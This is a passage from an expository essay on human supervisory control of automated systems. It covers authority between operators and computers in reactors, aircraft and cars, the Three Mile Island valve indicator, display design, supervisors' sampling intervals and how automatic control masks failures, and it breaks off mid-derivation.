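### Automatic reactor shutdown

In a typical pressurised-water reactor, several independent sensors measure each critical quantity. If enough of their readings, such as two out of four, pass a limit, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods. The rods fall into the core within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction.

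The second and third premises fail here because a crew could not reliably diagnose the fault and respond so quickly. The first matters little, since the costs are so unequal. Let *S* be the cost of a needless shutdown, *D* the cost of failing to shut down when necessary, and *p* the probability that a shutdown is necessary. Shutting down has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *S*/(*S* + *D*)

If *D* is 1,000 times *S*, this means shutting down whenever the probability exceeds about 0.1 percent. A supervisor's private knowledge of the electricity's value that afternoon would rarely change the decision.

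The operators can also shut the reactor down by hand, but they cannot keep it running past its limits.

After shutdown, operators have more time to act, so the case for human authority is stronger, though not conclusive. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back the flow because they believed there was too much water in the cooling system. Part of the core melted. Locking the operators out of the pump controls would have prevented that error, but a lockout would also stop operators from turning off pumps that had started by mistake. German designers compromised by requiring automatic systems to manage the first 30 minutes of an accident without needing action from the crew.

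Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the response to a burst tube in a reactor's steam generator, which requires closing off a pipe. As Inagaki reports, they compared a computer that waited for the operator's approval, one that acted unless the operator vetoed the action in time, and one that acted and then informed the operator. The version with a veto finished soonest on average, while the one that informed the operator afterwards produced the lowest mental workload. Because the operators were modelled, the results are better evidence that speed and low workload can conflict than of how a real crew would perform.

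### Limits that pilots can or cannot override

A flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. On the Airbus A320 in normal operation, the flight computers do not let the pilot exceed about 2.5 times the force of gravity or 67 degrees of bank. On the Boeing 777, the controls resist as the aircraft approaches certain limits, but the pilot can exceed them with enough force. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make the same distinction for cars. Under hard protection, the computer ignores a dangerous steering input for a while. Under soft protection, it stiffens the wheel, but the driver can still turn it.

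The main argument for soft protection is that an emergency may justify damaging the aircraft. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific before its crew regained control, and the loads reached roughly 5 times gravity. A hard limit of 2.5 times gravity might have made the recovery impossible, although envelope protection might also have prevented the dive.

A 2009 accident offers evidence both for and against letting software limit a pilot's commands. An A320 lost thrust in both engines and came down in the Hudson River. Its flight-envelope protection let the captain pull the stick fully back near the water without stalling, but it also kept the nose lower than he was commanding in the last seconds.

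Hard protection also allows sensor readings to override the pilot, even when they are false. In 2008, false readings of the angle between the wing and the airflow caused the computers of a Qantas A330 to push the nose down twice. The captain pulled back and at first got no response. The sudden movements injured more than 100 people. False readings of the same angle also triggered the automatic nose-down commands in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

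The first premise therefore applies differently to different limits. A pilot almost never has a reason to stall, so a hard limit on the wing's angle to the airflow does little harm when the readings are right. But a pilot may have a good reason to overload a wing when the alternative is hitting the sea.

An unconscious pilot meets none of the premises. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot of an impending collision with the ground and takes control if the pilot does not respond. If the pilot pulls up hard enough, the system does not intervene. The US Air Force credits the version on its F-16s with saving more than ten pilots.

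### The last second before takeoff

V1 is the speed by which a pilot must begin to stop to keep the aircraft on the runway. After an engine failure, the standard rule is to abort the takeoff below V1 and continue it at or above V1. According to Inagaki, the crew has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and start braking. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

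Hesitating before braking lengthens the distance an aircraft needs to stop. Suppose an aircraft is travelling at 75 metres a second and gaining 1 metre a second every second, and its brakes can slow it by 3 metres a second every second. If the pilot hesitates for two seconds, the aircraft stops about 200 metres further along the runway than if the pilot had braked immediately.

Inagaki compared the expected losses when the person or the computer decides, given that an alert has sounded. A much simpler version gives the idea. Let *h* be the probability that the pilot hesitates, *D* the cost of hesitating, and *C* the cost of a wrong decision. The pilot decides wrongly with probability *p* and the computer with probability *q*. The expected losses are *hD* + *pC* for the pilot and *qC* for the computer, so the computer should decide when

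*hD* > (*q* − *p*)*C*

Well below V1, plenty of runway remains and *D* is close to zero, so the pilot should make the decision when *p* is smaller than *q*. Close to V1, hesitating can do as much harm as deciding wrongly. In that case, if the computer is wrong 5 percent of the time and the pilot 2 percent, the computer should decide once the chance that the pilot hesitates exceeds 3 percent.

Inagaki's fuller analysis has the same pattern. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft's speed is far below V1, and the computer should have it just before V1 if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the situation. Inagaki concludes that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide.

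He also found that the pilot could keep authority throughout if the display changed. An "engine failure" message means stop before V1 and go after it, and pilots can make mistakes in working out which applies. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" instead, and people did better with it than with a conventional one. Inagaki reports, however, that decisions were still less accurate with this display than when authority was traded. The pilot's authority is also mostly formal, because the computer has in effect made the judgement when a pilot has a second to act and little choice but to follow the message.

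Inagaki and Sheridan apply similar reasoning to a driver who fails to brake. Let *d* be the probability that the computer recognises a dangerous situation, *n* the probability that it notices the driver's inaction, and *r* the probability that the driver responds to a warning. The chances of preventing the accident are

automatic braking: *dn*

warning: *dnr*

If *d* and *n* are 0.99 and *r* is 0.8, automatic braking succeeds 98 percent of the time and a warning succeeds 78 percent of the time. Automatic braking always does at least as well as a warning by this measure, but a false alarm is worse with automatic braking because needless braking may cause a rear-end collision.

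False alarms can be common even with a good detector. If one check in 10,000 finds real danger and the computer misjudges one safe situation in 1,000, it will brake needlessly about ten times for every time it brakes correctly. The false alarm rate has to be very low before the computer gets the power to act.

### Authority in advance

Defenders of human authority can reply that people exercise it beforehand by setting limits. An airline crew works out V1 before the aircraft moves and agrees which problems are worth stopping for. A computer that applied the same rule during the takeoff roll would carry out a decision that people had already made. This reply answers the second and third premises because people make the decision when they have time to think.

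It depends more on the first premise, because the person has to know which goals will matter in a situation that has not yet happened. A waterworks manager can forbid the TIS to drain a tank below 40 centimetres, but may not have considered a fire in the building.

It also matters whose decision the computer carries out. The supervisor has real authority if they set the limit and can see and change it. In other cases the decision belongs to the designer, as Wiener and Curry warned when discussing the DC-9 at Denver. Inagaki mentions that some aircraft hold back the fire bell after V1 until they have climbed to about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed. This delay is sensible because the crew should continue the takeoff anyway, but the designers made that choice for every crew.

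Inagaki would let designers give the computer more authority when two commands contradict each other. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, applied full thrust to climb away from a mountain but left the speed brakes out, and the aircraft crashed. He suggests that the computer should retract the brakes in such cases, because hardly anyone would want full thrust and speed brakes together. The computer would override the earlier command to serve the pilots' latest goal. The proposal depends on the contradiction being this clear.

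### Handing over control

When a person and a computer trade control, the signal to the actuator should not jump at the switch. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. Suppose a controller for the water tank adds an integral term *I* to the proportional rule:

*u* = *Ke* + *I*

If the person has been holding the inflow at *u*ₘ, the controller can match it by starting with

*I* = *u*ₘ − *Ke*

With an inflow of 4 litres a minute, an error of 1 centimetre and a gain of 1, the integral term *I* has to start at 3. If it started at zero, the inflow would drop to 1 litre a minute at transfer. If the controller had kept adding up errors during manual operation, the inflow could jump in the other direction, so *I* has to follow the manual signal. When control returns to the person, the system can ignore the lever until it passes through the current valve position, or gradually remove the difference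 between the two positions, as SUPERMAN did with its two arms.

Matching the signals of a pilot and an autopilot does not ensure that their goals match. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya unintentionally put the automation into go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb. He then tried to continue the landing without properly cancelling the mode. In Inagaki's account, the autopilot treated the pilot's push on the controls as a disturbance and applied more force against it, and the pilot pushed harder. The aircraft crashed, killing 264 people. The pilot and autopilot had neither traded control nor usefully shared it. If the autopilot disconnects when the pilot pushes hard enough, the pilot can override it, but a pilot who leans on the controls by accident may also disconnect it.

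The timing is harder to design than the match. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, describe transfers that come late and with a bump because the automation handles a disturbance until it no longer can. The pilot then gets control at the worst moment. They propose displaying how much of the actuators' range remains. In simplified form, for an actuator signal *u* with limit *u*ₘₐₓ, this is

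*c* = 1 − |*u*|/*u*ₘₐₓ

A pilot who sees *c* falling knows that the autopilot is nearing its limit and can prepare to take over before *c* reaches zero.

Eraslan and colleagues also tried a second arrangement, in which the pilot leaves the autopilot in control and helps it by entering two estimates, one of which is how much effectiveness the actuators have lost. An airline pilot and several university students flew the simulations. Both arrangements kept the aircraft closer to its intended path and preserved more of the actuators' range. The group was small, but the second result suggests that supervisors can sometimes use their authority better by changing what the TIS assumes than by taking the controls.

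Some designs avoid a sudden transfer of control by keeping the automation working through a failure. Mike Carriker, then Boeing's chief pilot for new aircraft, gave an example in 2012 in comments published by the Flight Safety Foundation. If both engines of a 787 fail, the autopilot stays on, powered by a small turbine in the airstream, during attempts to restart the engines.

An early request for help is valuable when a person must take over, but Pritchett complains that most autonomous systems cannot recognise their limits and request help. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a proposal for air traffic management, divides the process into identifying the need for help, deciding when and how to present that need, obtaining the person's response, and having the automation carry out the solution. The proposal adapts the timing of requests to the situation but keeps their level of detail constant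 so that people know what to expect.

Inagaki cites an experiment on trading control in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance.

### Two hands on one control

Haptic shared control challenges the idea that commands should flow only downwards. A motor in the joystick or steering wheel pushes towards the computer's target position, while the person pushes towards another. *Systematic Framework for Teleoperation with Haptic Shared Control* (Smisek, 2017) places this method between direct control and automation. The operator keeps contributing to the task, which preserves skill and situational awareness.

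A simple model treats both as springs. If the person pulls the handle towards *x*ₕ with stiffness *k*ₕ, and the computer pulls it towards *x*ₐ with stiffness *k*ₐ, the handle comes to rest at

*x* = (*k*ₕ*x*ₕ + *k*ₐ*x*ₐ)/(*k*ₕ + *k*ₐ)

Suppose the person's and the computer's target positions for the handle are 4 centimetres apart, and the person's arm has a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre. If the computer's stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, the handle stops 1 centimetre from the person's target, and the person must apply 4 newtons to hold it exactly on target. If the computer's stiffness is 900, the handle stops 3 centimetres away, and holding it on target takes 36 newtons. Authority here is a matter of degree, and it changes when the person tenses a muscle, because that stiffens the arm.

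Smisek made the guidance depend on how tightly the operator gripped the handle. He tested one version in which a firmer grip strengthened the guidance and another in which a firmer grip weakened it. With the grip-dependent method, operators performed better than under manual control or with weak fixed guidance, and they needed much less effort to resist wrong guidance. Separately, he tuned the guidance force to the properties of a relaxed arm, which reduced physical and mental workload and kept performance satisfactory.

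He also found that guidance can be dangerous because it can cancel the natural force that comes back from the remote arm, hiding errors in the computer's model of the task. For example, if the guidance pushes the hand towards a wall with 4 newtons and the wall's reaction pushes back with 4, the operator feels nothing while the arm presses on the wall.

Control is still hierarchical overall, because a person sets the goal, can switch the guidance off and can usually overpower it. The shared handle then produces a single command for the TIS below, as in the NASA patent for bilevel control. At the handle itself, however, control runs both ways, since each side changes the other's next movement. The computer's force also needs an upper limit, or the person's ability to override it will depend on their strength.

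### Dependence in both directions

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from interdependence, the ways people and robots rely on each other during joint activity. Its broader objection is that a scheme leaves out these relationships if it only assigns each task to one side or ranks how much autonomy the machine has. For example, a robot may be able to grasp a door handle but need a person to identify it, while the person needs the robot's force readings to tell whether the door is locked.

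Their method is to identify who can do each part of a task, who could assist, and what each side would then have to observe, predict and direct. A robot that can finish a job unaided may still need an interface through which a person can correct it partway through. In an earlier experiment with simulated block collecting, some of the same researchers found that giving a software agent more autonomy did not keep improving the team's results, because people found it harder to follow what the agent was doing.

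They also point to the Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013, in which 26 teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a restricted link. The robot had to drive a vehicle, walk over rough ground and connect a hose. The team from Johnson and Bradshaw's institute used the method and won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The result shows that the method can produce an excellent system, but not how much the method contributed to the win, because the teams also differed in walking software and skill.

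Defenders of the hierarchy can answer that dependence is different from authority, since a manager depends on staff for information, skill and warnings without taking orders from them. Sheridan's scheme allows for this kind of dependence. His HIS gives advice and asks for clarification, and a TIS can report that it cannot reach a subgoal. If the robot suggests another route and the supervisor accepts it, the robot has provided information, but the supervisor has still given the command.

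This answer preserves the one-way rule for commands, but the rule is of little help to a designer beyond that. Two systems can have identical lines of authority while only one lets the supervisor see why the robot has stopped and correct that step. In the other, the supervisor has full formal authority but may have to take over the whole task or abandon it.

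## What feedback reaches the supervisor

A supervisor has to find out why a robot stopped before correcting it. In a layered system, nearly all of that information passes through a sensor, a TIS and an HIS, and each can change it. Sheridan therefore distinguishes the true state of a process, which is "knowable only experimentally", from the state the sensors measure.

### The path of one measurement

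Suppose the water tank, several kilometres from the control room, stands at 98 centimetres when a pipe bursts and starts draining it at 200 litres a minute. The TIS opens the valve further, but the extra inflow hardly helps. A minute later the level is about 79 centimetres.

Ripples make the gauge reading jump about even when the average level is steady. To keep the valve from following every ripple, the TIS smooths the readings. If *h* is the latest reading and *s* the smoothed level, then

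*s*ₙₑₓₜ = *s* + *α*(*h* − *s*)

With ten readings a second and *α* at 0.02, the filter has a time constant of 5 seconds. A minute after the burst, the smoothed level is about 1.5 centimetres too high.

The link to the control room adds a longer delay because the HIS collects only one reading a minute from each tank. Sampling adds about half the sampling interval to a loop's delay, according to *The Best Sample Interval for Process Control*, an article for control engineers. This adds a twentieth of a second inside the TIS but half a minute on the link. The article recommends taking four to ten readings within the dead time, the delay before a process responds, so a process with a one-minute dead time should be read every 6 to 15 seconds. The link is fast enough for a supervisor who looks every ten minutes, but too slow for controlling such a process remotely.

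Suppose the HIS then plots a ten-minute average to make the graph easier to read. Nine of the last ten readings are 98 and the latest is 79, so the screen shows 96. The displayed level is 17 centimetres too high, although every instrument and program is working as designed.

Averaging can also hide a swing. If the level rises and falls once every ten minutes, its ten-minute average stays constant. Infrequent readings can hide a swing too. If a pump makes the level rise and fall once a minute, readings taken once a minute all show the same level. The designer can reduce these problems by having the TIS send the highest and lowest levels along with the average, and report at once when the level has changed by 2 centimetres. The TIS would send that report within about 10 seconds of the burst.

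The display itself can fail without any sign. *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980) describes a widely used keyboard with a "no scroll" key that operators could press by accident when resting their hands. The key froze the screen without any indication. A frozen reading of 98 looks the same as a steady reading from a well-controlled tank unless the screen also shows the time of the reading.

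### Command, state and estimate

A display can report the command that the computer sent, the state that a sensor measured, or the computer's estimate of the state. For a valve, these differ as follows:

| Report | Basis | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Command sent: "close" | The computer's own output | A jammed valve, a dead motor or a cut cable |
| State achieved: closed | A position sensor on the valve | A faulty sensor |
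| Estimate: probably closed | Other measurements and a model of the process | A faulty model or faulty measurements |

In Sheridan's diagrams, the computers contain internal models that can produce such estimates. Control engineers call a program of this kind an estimator or observer. A simple one for the tank's level is

*g*′ = (*u* − *w*)/*A* + *L*(*h* − *g*)

Here *g* is the estimated level, *u* the commanded inflow, *w* the measured consumption, *A* the volume the tank holds per centimetre of level (10 litres), and *h* the gauge reading. The first term predicts the change in level from the command. The second term pulls the estimate towards the gauge reading, and *L* sets how strongly.

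An estimate may reflect little more than the operator's command. Suppose the valve jams shut while an operator is commanding an inflow of 2 litres a minute to match consumption. If the gauge has also failed and the program ignores it, *L* is zero, and the estimate stays at 98 centimetres while the tank loses 12 centimetres an hour. With a working gauge and *L* at 0.1 per minute, the estimate follows the falling level and settles 2 centimetres above it.

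### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

In March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island took an indication that a valve had been commanded to close to mean that it had closed. At four in the morning, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened, as designed. The reactor shut down after 8 seconds. After 13 seconds the pressure had fallen enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut.

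Official investigators found that the relief valve at Three Mile Island stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of its capacity, through the valve and a drain line. The plant had installed an indicator light for the valve after it stuck open a year earlier, but the light showed only whether the control system had sent the signal to close it.

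Bayes' rule expresses how little the light revealed. Let *p* be the probability that the valve has stuck open. The light gives the same indication whether or not the valve has moved, so

P(open | light) = *p* × 1 / (*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1) = *p*

The light gave the operators no evidence that the valve was shut, whereas a position sensor would have given them some. If the probability *p* that the valve is open is 2 percent before the reading, and the sensor is right 99 percent of the time, a reading of "closed" lowers that probability to about 0.02 percent.

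The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary 28 Mar 79* lists the valve's missing position indicator as one of the accident's root causes and says that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate substitute. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to show the position of such valves in the control room, using a position sensor or a reliable sign of flow in the discharge pipe.

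When the operators cut back the emergency cooling, they misinterpreted a correct measurement of the rising water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. Normally a high level there meant that the whole system had plenty of water. But with the valve at the top of the tank open, steam formed in the reactor and pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the operators could no longer reliably estimate the amount of water in the reactor from the level in the tank.

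Sheridan distinguishes knowledge, which is how specific a belief is, from calibration, which is how well it matches the truth. An operator who is certain that a valve is shut has very specific knowledge, but it may be false. Sheridan adds that if someone gives a possibility a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it through Bayesian updating. The operators in this case were probably not that certain, but they disregarded other signs of an open valve for more than two hours.

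### Loose coupling in normal and abnormal running

Sheridan and Hennessy observe that activities at different levels of a hierarchy tend to be only loosely coupled, which hides the lower levels from the supervisor. This separation can be efficient in normal running, because a supervisor with 20 tanks does not need to follow 20 valve openings while every tank holds its level. But it makes the system's state very difficult to work out in abnormal running.

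Sheridan's measure of uncertainty, entropy, can show how much more the supervisor then needs to know. If a system may be in several states with probabilities *p*, its entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Suppose each TIS can be in automatic control, in manual control, stopped, or cut off and holding an old set point. In a normal week, each is 99 percent likely to be in automatic control, and the other three states share the remaining 1 percent equally. The uncertainty is about 0.1 bits per TIS, or 2 bits for all 20. After a lightning strike that leaves all four states equally likely for each TIS, the total is 40 bits. The supervisor then needs 20 times as much information about the system's configuration, and a screen that shows only 20 water levels provides little of it.

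Sheridan and Hennessy conclude that designers have to provide aids specifically for abnormal operation. At Three Mile Island, the firm that designed the control room had never systematically evaluated how well the room would work in a serious accident. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two hours behind, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel.

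### What the supervisor and the computers can account for

Sheridan and Hennessy include a Venn diagram, credited to Boff and colleagues, with overlapping areas for the human, the HIS and several TIS. The diagram can be used to show who has a working model of what. The TIS area covers what the equipment can do, and its overlaps with the other areas cover the capabilities that the supervisor understands or the HIS has in its model. The tank examples here are additions.

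| Area | Predicted result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human, HIS and TIS | Person and computer can cooperate effectively | The supervisor asks for a higher level and the HIS changes the set point |
| HIS and TIS, but not the human | The supervisor does not ask for the option, and takes its use for an error | The HIS fills a tank early to save electricity, and the supervisor stops it |
| Human and TIS, but not the HIS | The supervisor gives the HIS wrong instructions about the equipment, and a manual override has unforeseen effects | The supervisor opens a bypass pipe that is missing from the computer's model |
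| TIS only | Events occur that "cannot happen" as far as the human and the HIS are concerned | Two tanks on one water main start to disturb each other's levels |
| Human, but not the TIS | The supervisor demands something the system cannot do | The supervisor asks for a faster rise than a fully open valve can produce |

More than one TIS can also cause the same action. If pressure in a water main drops, the supervisor cannot tell from the drop alone which of 20 valves has opened.

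Sheridan and Hennessy recommend that the HIS show the supervisor the available options. This matters more if the HIS can learn, because the area it shares with the TIS may then grow without the supervisor noticing.

The diagram describes what people understand about a system better than what they believe about its present state. An operator may know that a relief valve can stick open and still be wrong about whether it has. Operators need training or explanation to avoid misunderstanding the system, and a measurement to avoid being wrong about its present state.

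Sheridan and Hennessy suggest looking for gaps in operators' understanding by asking them how likely each possible response to an action is, then comparing their answers with what happens. An operator whose confident predictions often fail needs better training or information. The US Weather Service had collected probability forecasts for about 15 years and gave its forecasters modest feedback on their accuracy. Designers could take a similar test by watching recordings of real operations and predicting what the operators will do next.

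### Which loop is active

A mode determines which local loops a TIS is running and the goal of each. Mode confusion occurs when a supervisor believes that one loop is active but the computer is running another, or none. The supervisor may read the current state of the process correctly and still predict wrongly what it will do next, because a speed of 137 knots may not last unless the automation is holding it there.

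In July 2013, the pilot of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco too high. He selected an autopilot mode that, with the settings at the time, made the aircraft start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. He expected the autothrottle to hold the speed at 137 knots, but his actions had put it into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them. The speed fell by about 1 knot a second over the last half minute and reached 103 knots. The aircraft struck the sea wall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

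The cockpit displays showed both the falling speed and the word HOLD. The pilots could infer from HOLD that the speed loop was open only if they remembered how several modes interacted. A message such as "speed not controlled" would have shown this directly. US investigators mainly blamed the crew's handling of the approach, but also cited the complexity of the automation and inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training.

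### How often to look

A supervisor who cannot watch everything has to decide when to look at each part of the system. Sheridan's 1970 paper *How often supervisor should sample* gives a way to calculate how long to wait between samples to get the most value from a process, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls after each sample using the best information available. The method is Bayesian preposterior analysis, which estimates the value of a sample before the supervisor takes it. For each possible reading, the supervisor works out the best control setting and how much it would improve the result. The average of these improvements, weighted by the probability of each reading, is the expected benefit of sampling.

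A much simpler formula, offered here as an illustration and not taken from Sheridan's paper, shows the trade-off. Let *c* be the cost of a look and *τ* the time between looks, so that looking costs *c*/*τ* per unit of time. After each look, the information becomes outdated, and the loss it causes per unit of time grows steadily from zero at a rate *v*. Over the whole interval this loss averages *vτ*/2. The supervisor therefore wants to minimise

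*J* = *c*/*τ* + *vτ*/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives −*c*/*τ*² + *v*/2 = 0, and therefore

*τ* = √(2*c*/*v*)

With *c* at 2 and *v* at 0.01, the best interval is √400, or 20 time units. Looking and outdated information then each add 0.1 to the loss, for a total of 0.2. An interval of 10 or 40 gives a total of 0.25, so a supervisor who misjudges the best interval by a factor of two increases the loss by only 25 percent.

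The result is more sensitive to a change of mode. If a local loop stops working, *v* might rise from 0.01 to 1, and the best interval would then drop from 20 to 2. Mode confusion therefore also makes people look too seldom. A supervisor who still believes that the loop is active and looks every 20 units has a cost of 10.1, about five times the new minimum of 2.

The best interval between checks also depends on the last reading. If a tank's level can fall by at most 0.4 centimetres a minute and must stay above 90 centimetres, a supervisor who sees 98 can wait 20 minutes before checking again, while one who sees 92 should check within 5.

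Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people with the calculated optimum in a task where they predicted a randomly varying signal and chose when to sample it. Their score combined a penalty for sampling with the average squared error of their predictions. Participants tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when these were best. Sheridan and Rouse also calculated the task conditions under which each person's behaviour would have been nearest to optimal. Someone who samples too often, for instance, may be acting as though the penalty for sampling were smaller than it is.

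Long intervals between readings can be hard to accept because the supervisor must rely on a guess. Suppose a level wanders around a known average with variance *V*, and a reading's value for prediction decays as *e*^(−*at*). Without any readings, the supervisor can predict the average, with an expected squared error of *V*. A reading reduces that error by *Ve*^(−2*at*) after time *t*, which adds up to *V*/(2*a*) over all later time. If the penalty for taking a reading exceeds this total, the best policy is never to take one. With a variance of 9 cm² and *a* at 0.05 per minute, the limit is 90 cm²·min.

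Another rule comes from the sampling theorem of information theory. To reconstruct a signal with no frequencies above *W* cycles a second, an observer has to sample it at least 2*W* times a second. Moray reports an experiment by John Senders and colleagues in which people watched four meters whose needles moved at random, some faster than others, and pressed a button when a needle passed a limit. Beginners looked in varied patterns, such as clockwise around the display. After several hours of practice, they looked at each meter about as often as the theorem predicts. Other experiments, including one by Moray and colleagues, found different patterns, possibly because people follow the theorem only when the task takes nearly all their capacity.

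That capacity is limited because a person can read only one instrument at a time. If each look at instrument *i* takes *d*ᵢ seconds, the supervisor can keep up only if

Σ 2*W*ᵢ*d*ᵢ ≤ 1

If each tank's signal has a highest frequency of 0.01 cycles a second and each look takes 2 seconds, 20 tanks would take 80 percent of the supervisor's time, and 25 would take all of it. In practice, the demand is lower when the local loops are working. Moray describes normal supervision as a search for variables outside their limits, which does not require reconstructing every movement of the signal.

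The display equipment also affects the best interval. If the HIS gets a new reading only once a minute, looking every ten seconds provides no extra information. Moray points out that an operator has to take an action to call up a variable on a computer screen, but only has to look at a conventional panel. Having to go through several menus to reach a reading raises *c*, which gives the supervisor reason to look less often.

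### Trust and checking

According to Sheridan and Hennessy, what supervisors can find out about a system, particularly in an emergency, influences whether they trust its lower levels to carry out a command. Supervisors who lack that trust may spend much extra time checking low-level functions, even if the system is trustworthy, because their behaviour depends on how trustworthy it seems to them.

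In the illustrative formula, trust affects the value of *v* that the supervisor believes in. At the best interval, the expected cost of supervision is √(2*cv*). If manual operation costs *m* per unit of time, a supervisor who believes the rate is *v*ₚ will take over when

√(2*cv*ₚ) > *m*

With *c* at 2 and *m* at 0.5, this happens once *v*ₚ exceeds 0.0625. If the true rate is 0.01, the supervisor gives up an arrangement that could have cost 0.2 for one that costs 0.5. Sheridan and Hennessy add that beyond some point an operator who distrusts the automation may be more efficient without it. This is consistent with the formula, since looking every 4 units costs 0.5 for the looks alone.

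Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish between whether the supervisor can predict an action's consequences and whether those consequences are desirable. If trouble is unavoidable, the supervisor would at least like to see it coming. Trust also has to cover the system's reports about itself, such as a warning light. Trust should become more accurate with experience if the system gives reasonable feedback. Novices usually distrust a new system, which they consider partly appropriate because novices are unreliable themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy warn that making a system's workings more visible does not necessarily increase trust. This need not be a drawback, since a clearer view of a poor system ought to reduce trust.

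### Summary and direct displays

Moray puts the capacity of short-term memory at about seven items, or about three when new items keep replacing old ones, so a supervisor with 20 tanks needs summaries. But Moray reports that some operators preferred older systems with poorer displays because they felt they were controlling the process itself. With new displays and full automation, they felt they were only moving the indicators.

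Sheridan and Hennessy propose that the best solution is "probably" to provide alternative modes of display and control. Some modes would give the supervisor more direct contact with the details of the task, while others would work through an intelligent intermediary, which they call "an honest and trustworthy broker". For the tank, the HIS might normally display "all levels within limits", while another screen showed the latest gauge readings, the valve positions and the time of each measurement.

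This arrangement protects the supervisor from a bad summary only if the direct screen takes its data from an earlier point in the path. If both screens use the same ten-minute average, both will show 96 centimetres when the tank stands at 79. The direct screen must also be easy to reach, or the supervisor will seldom compare the two.

US nuclear regulators had already moved towards such a combination in late 1982, when they set requirements for a safety parameter display system, which gathers a small set of critical plant variables in one place. The display supplements the ordinary control-room instruments, so operators can still consult the individual readings.

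In the 1990s, Kim Vicente and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested a related idea on a simulated process with two water reservoirs. One display showed the physical components and their settings. The other added higher-level information calculated from the measurements, such as whether the water entering and leaving a reservoir accounted for the change in its level. In the longest study, six people operated the process almost daily for about six months, three with each display. Those who had the added information performed more consistently.

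The result supports adding calculated information to direct readings, although the groups were very small. It is less informative about Sheridan and Hennessy's full proposal because both groups could see the physical components throughout, so nobody worked with a summary alone or had to decide when to switch from it to the details.

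## Where failures are detected, and where they are hidden

When a reservoir leaks, a TIS that is working well opens the valve to replace the lost water, so the level alone may not reveal the leak. Comparing inflow and outflow with the change in level can reveal it even while the level is steady.

Moray calls failure detection, along with monitoring, perhaps the central task in supervisory control. He defines it as detecting a lasting change in a system's behaviour that will keep its outputs out of range too long for the system to cope by itself. A slow leak can be a failure in this sense from the start, but an alarm based only on the outputs cannot detect it until the level falls.

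### Six kinds of failure

Each level can detect only failures that affect the information it receives. The table is for a water tank with one gauge and one valve, and an HIS without a model of the process.

| Failure | TIS | HIS | Supervisor | Extra information that helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased sensor | No | No | Only by inspecting the tank | A second gauge or a model of the process |
| Saturated actuator | Yes, from its own signal to the valve | If the TIS reports that signal | If the HIS displays it | None |
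| Wrong subgoal | If it is outside the TIS's limits | No, because the HIS produced it | If the screen shows the subgoal | The original request, shown beside the subgoal |
| Lost link | If it expects regular messages | If it expects regular messages | If the screen shows the age of each reading | A message at fixed intervals |
| Faulty display | No | Rarely | If the picture is implausible | An instrument with its own wiring |
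| Mistaken command | If it is outside the TIS's limits | If it breaks a stored rule | Sometimes, on seeing it repeated | Knowledge of what the command was for |

A biased sensor is the hardest failure to detect. If the gauge reads 5 centimetres too high, the TIS brings the reading to 100 but the water only to 95. It then computes an error of zero, so nothing in the local loop indicates a fault, and the HIS and the supervisor receive the same false reading.

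A lost link can be just as hard to notice if the TIS reports only when the level changes, because silence could mean that the level is steady or that someone has cut the cable. A short message every minute removes the ambiguity.

The TIS cannot distinguish a wrong subgoal from a mistaken command, because both arrive as valid instructions, even though neither should have been sent. If the supervisor asks for tank 2 and the HIS sends the instruction to tank 12, a screen that shows both numbers reveals the wrong subgoal. Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish between slips, in which operators do something other than what they intended, such as typing 10 for 100, and mistakes, in which the intention itself turns out to be inappropriate. Repeating the command on the screen can reveal a slip, but a mistaken command will match what the operator intended, so only someone or something with different information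 can question it.

Moray cites growing evidence that operators of complex systems make errors quite often, but notice and correct them before the system's performance noticeably suffers. Performance records alone therefore understate how often operators err.

### How good control hides a failure

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, an effect known as masking. The controller counteracts each change in a variable, so the trend does not become apparent until it is beyond control.

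Suppose the tank's valve supplies 4 litres a minute when fully open. At 50 percent it supplies the 2 litres a minute that the building draws, and the level stays at 100 centimetres. A pipe then starts to leak, and the leak grows by 0.04 litres a minute every minute, so the TIS needs to open the valve by one more percentage point each minute. The controller has a gain of 2 litres a minute per centimetre and an integral term *I*:

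*u* = 2*e* + *I*, where *I*′ = 0.1*e*

The tank holds 10 litres per centimetre, so its level changes at a rate of

*h*′ = (*u* − 2 − 0.04*t*)/10

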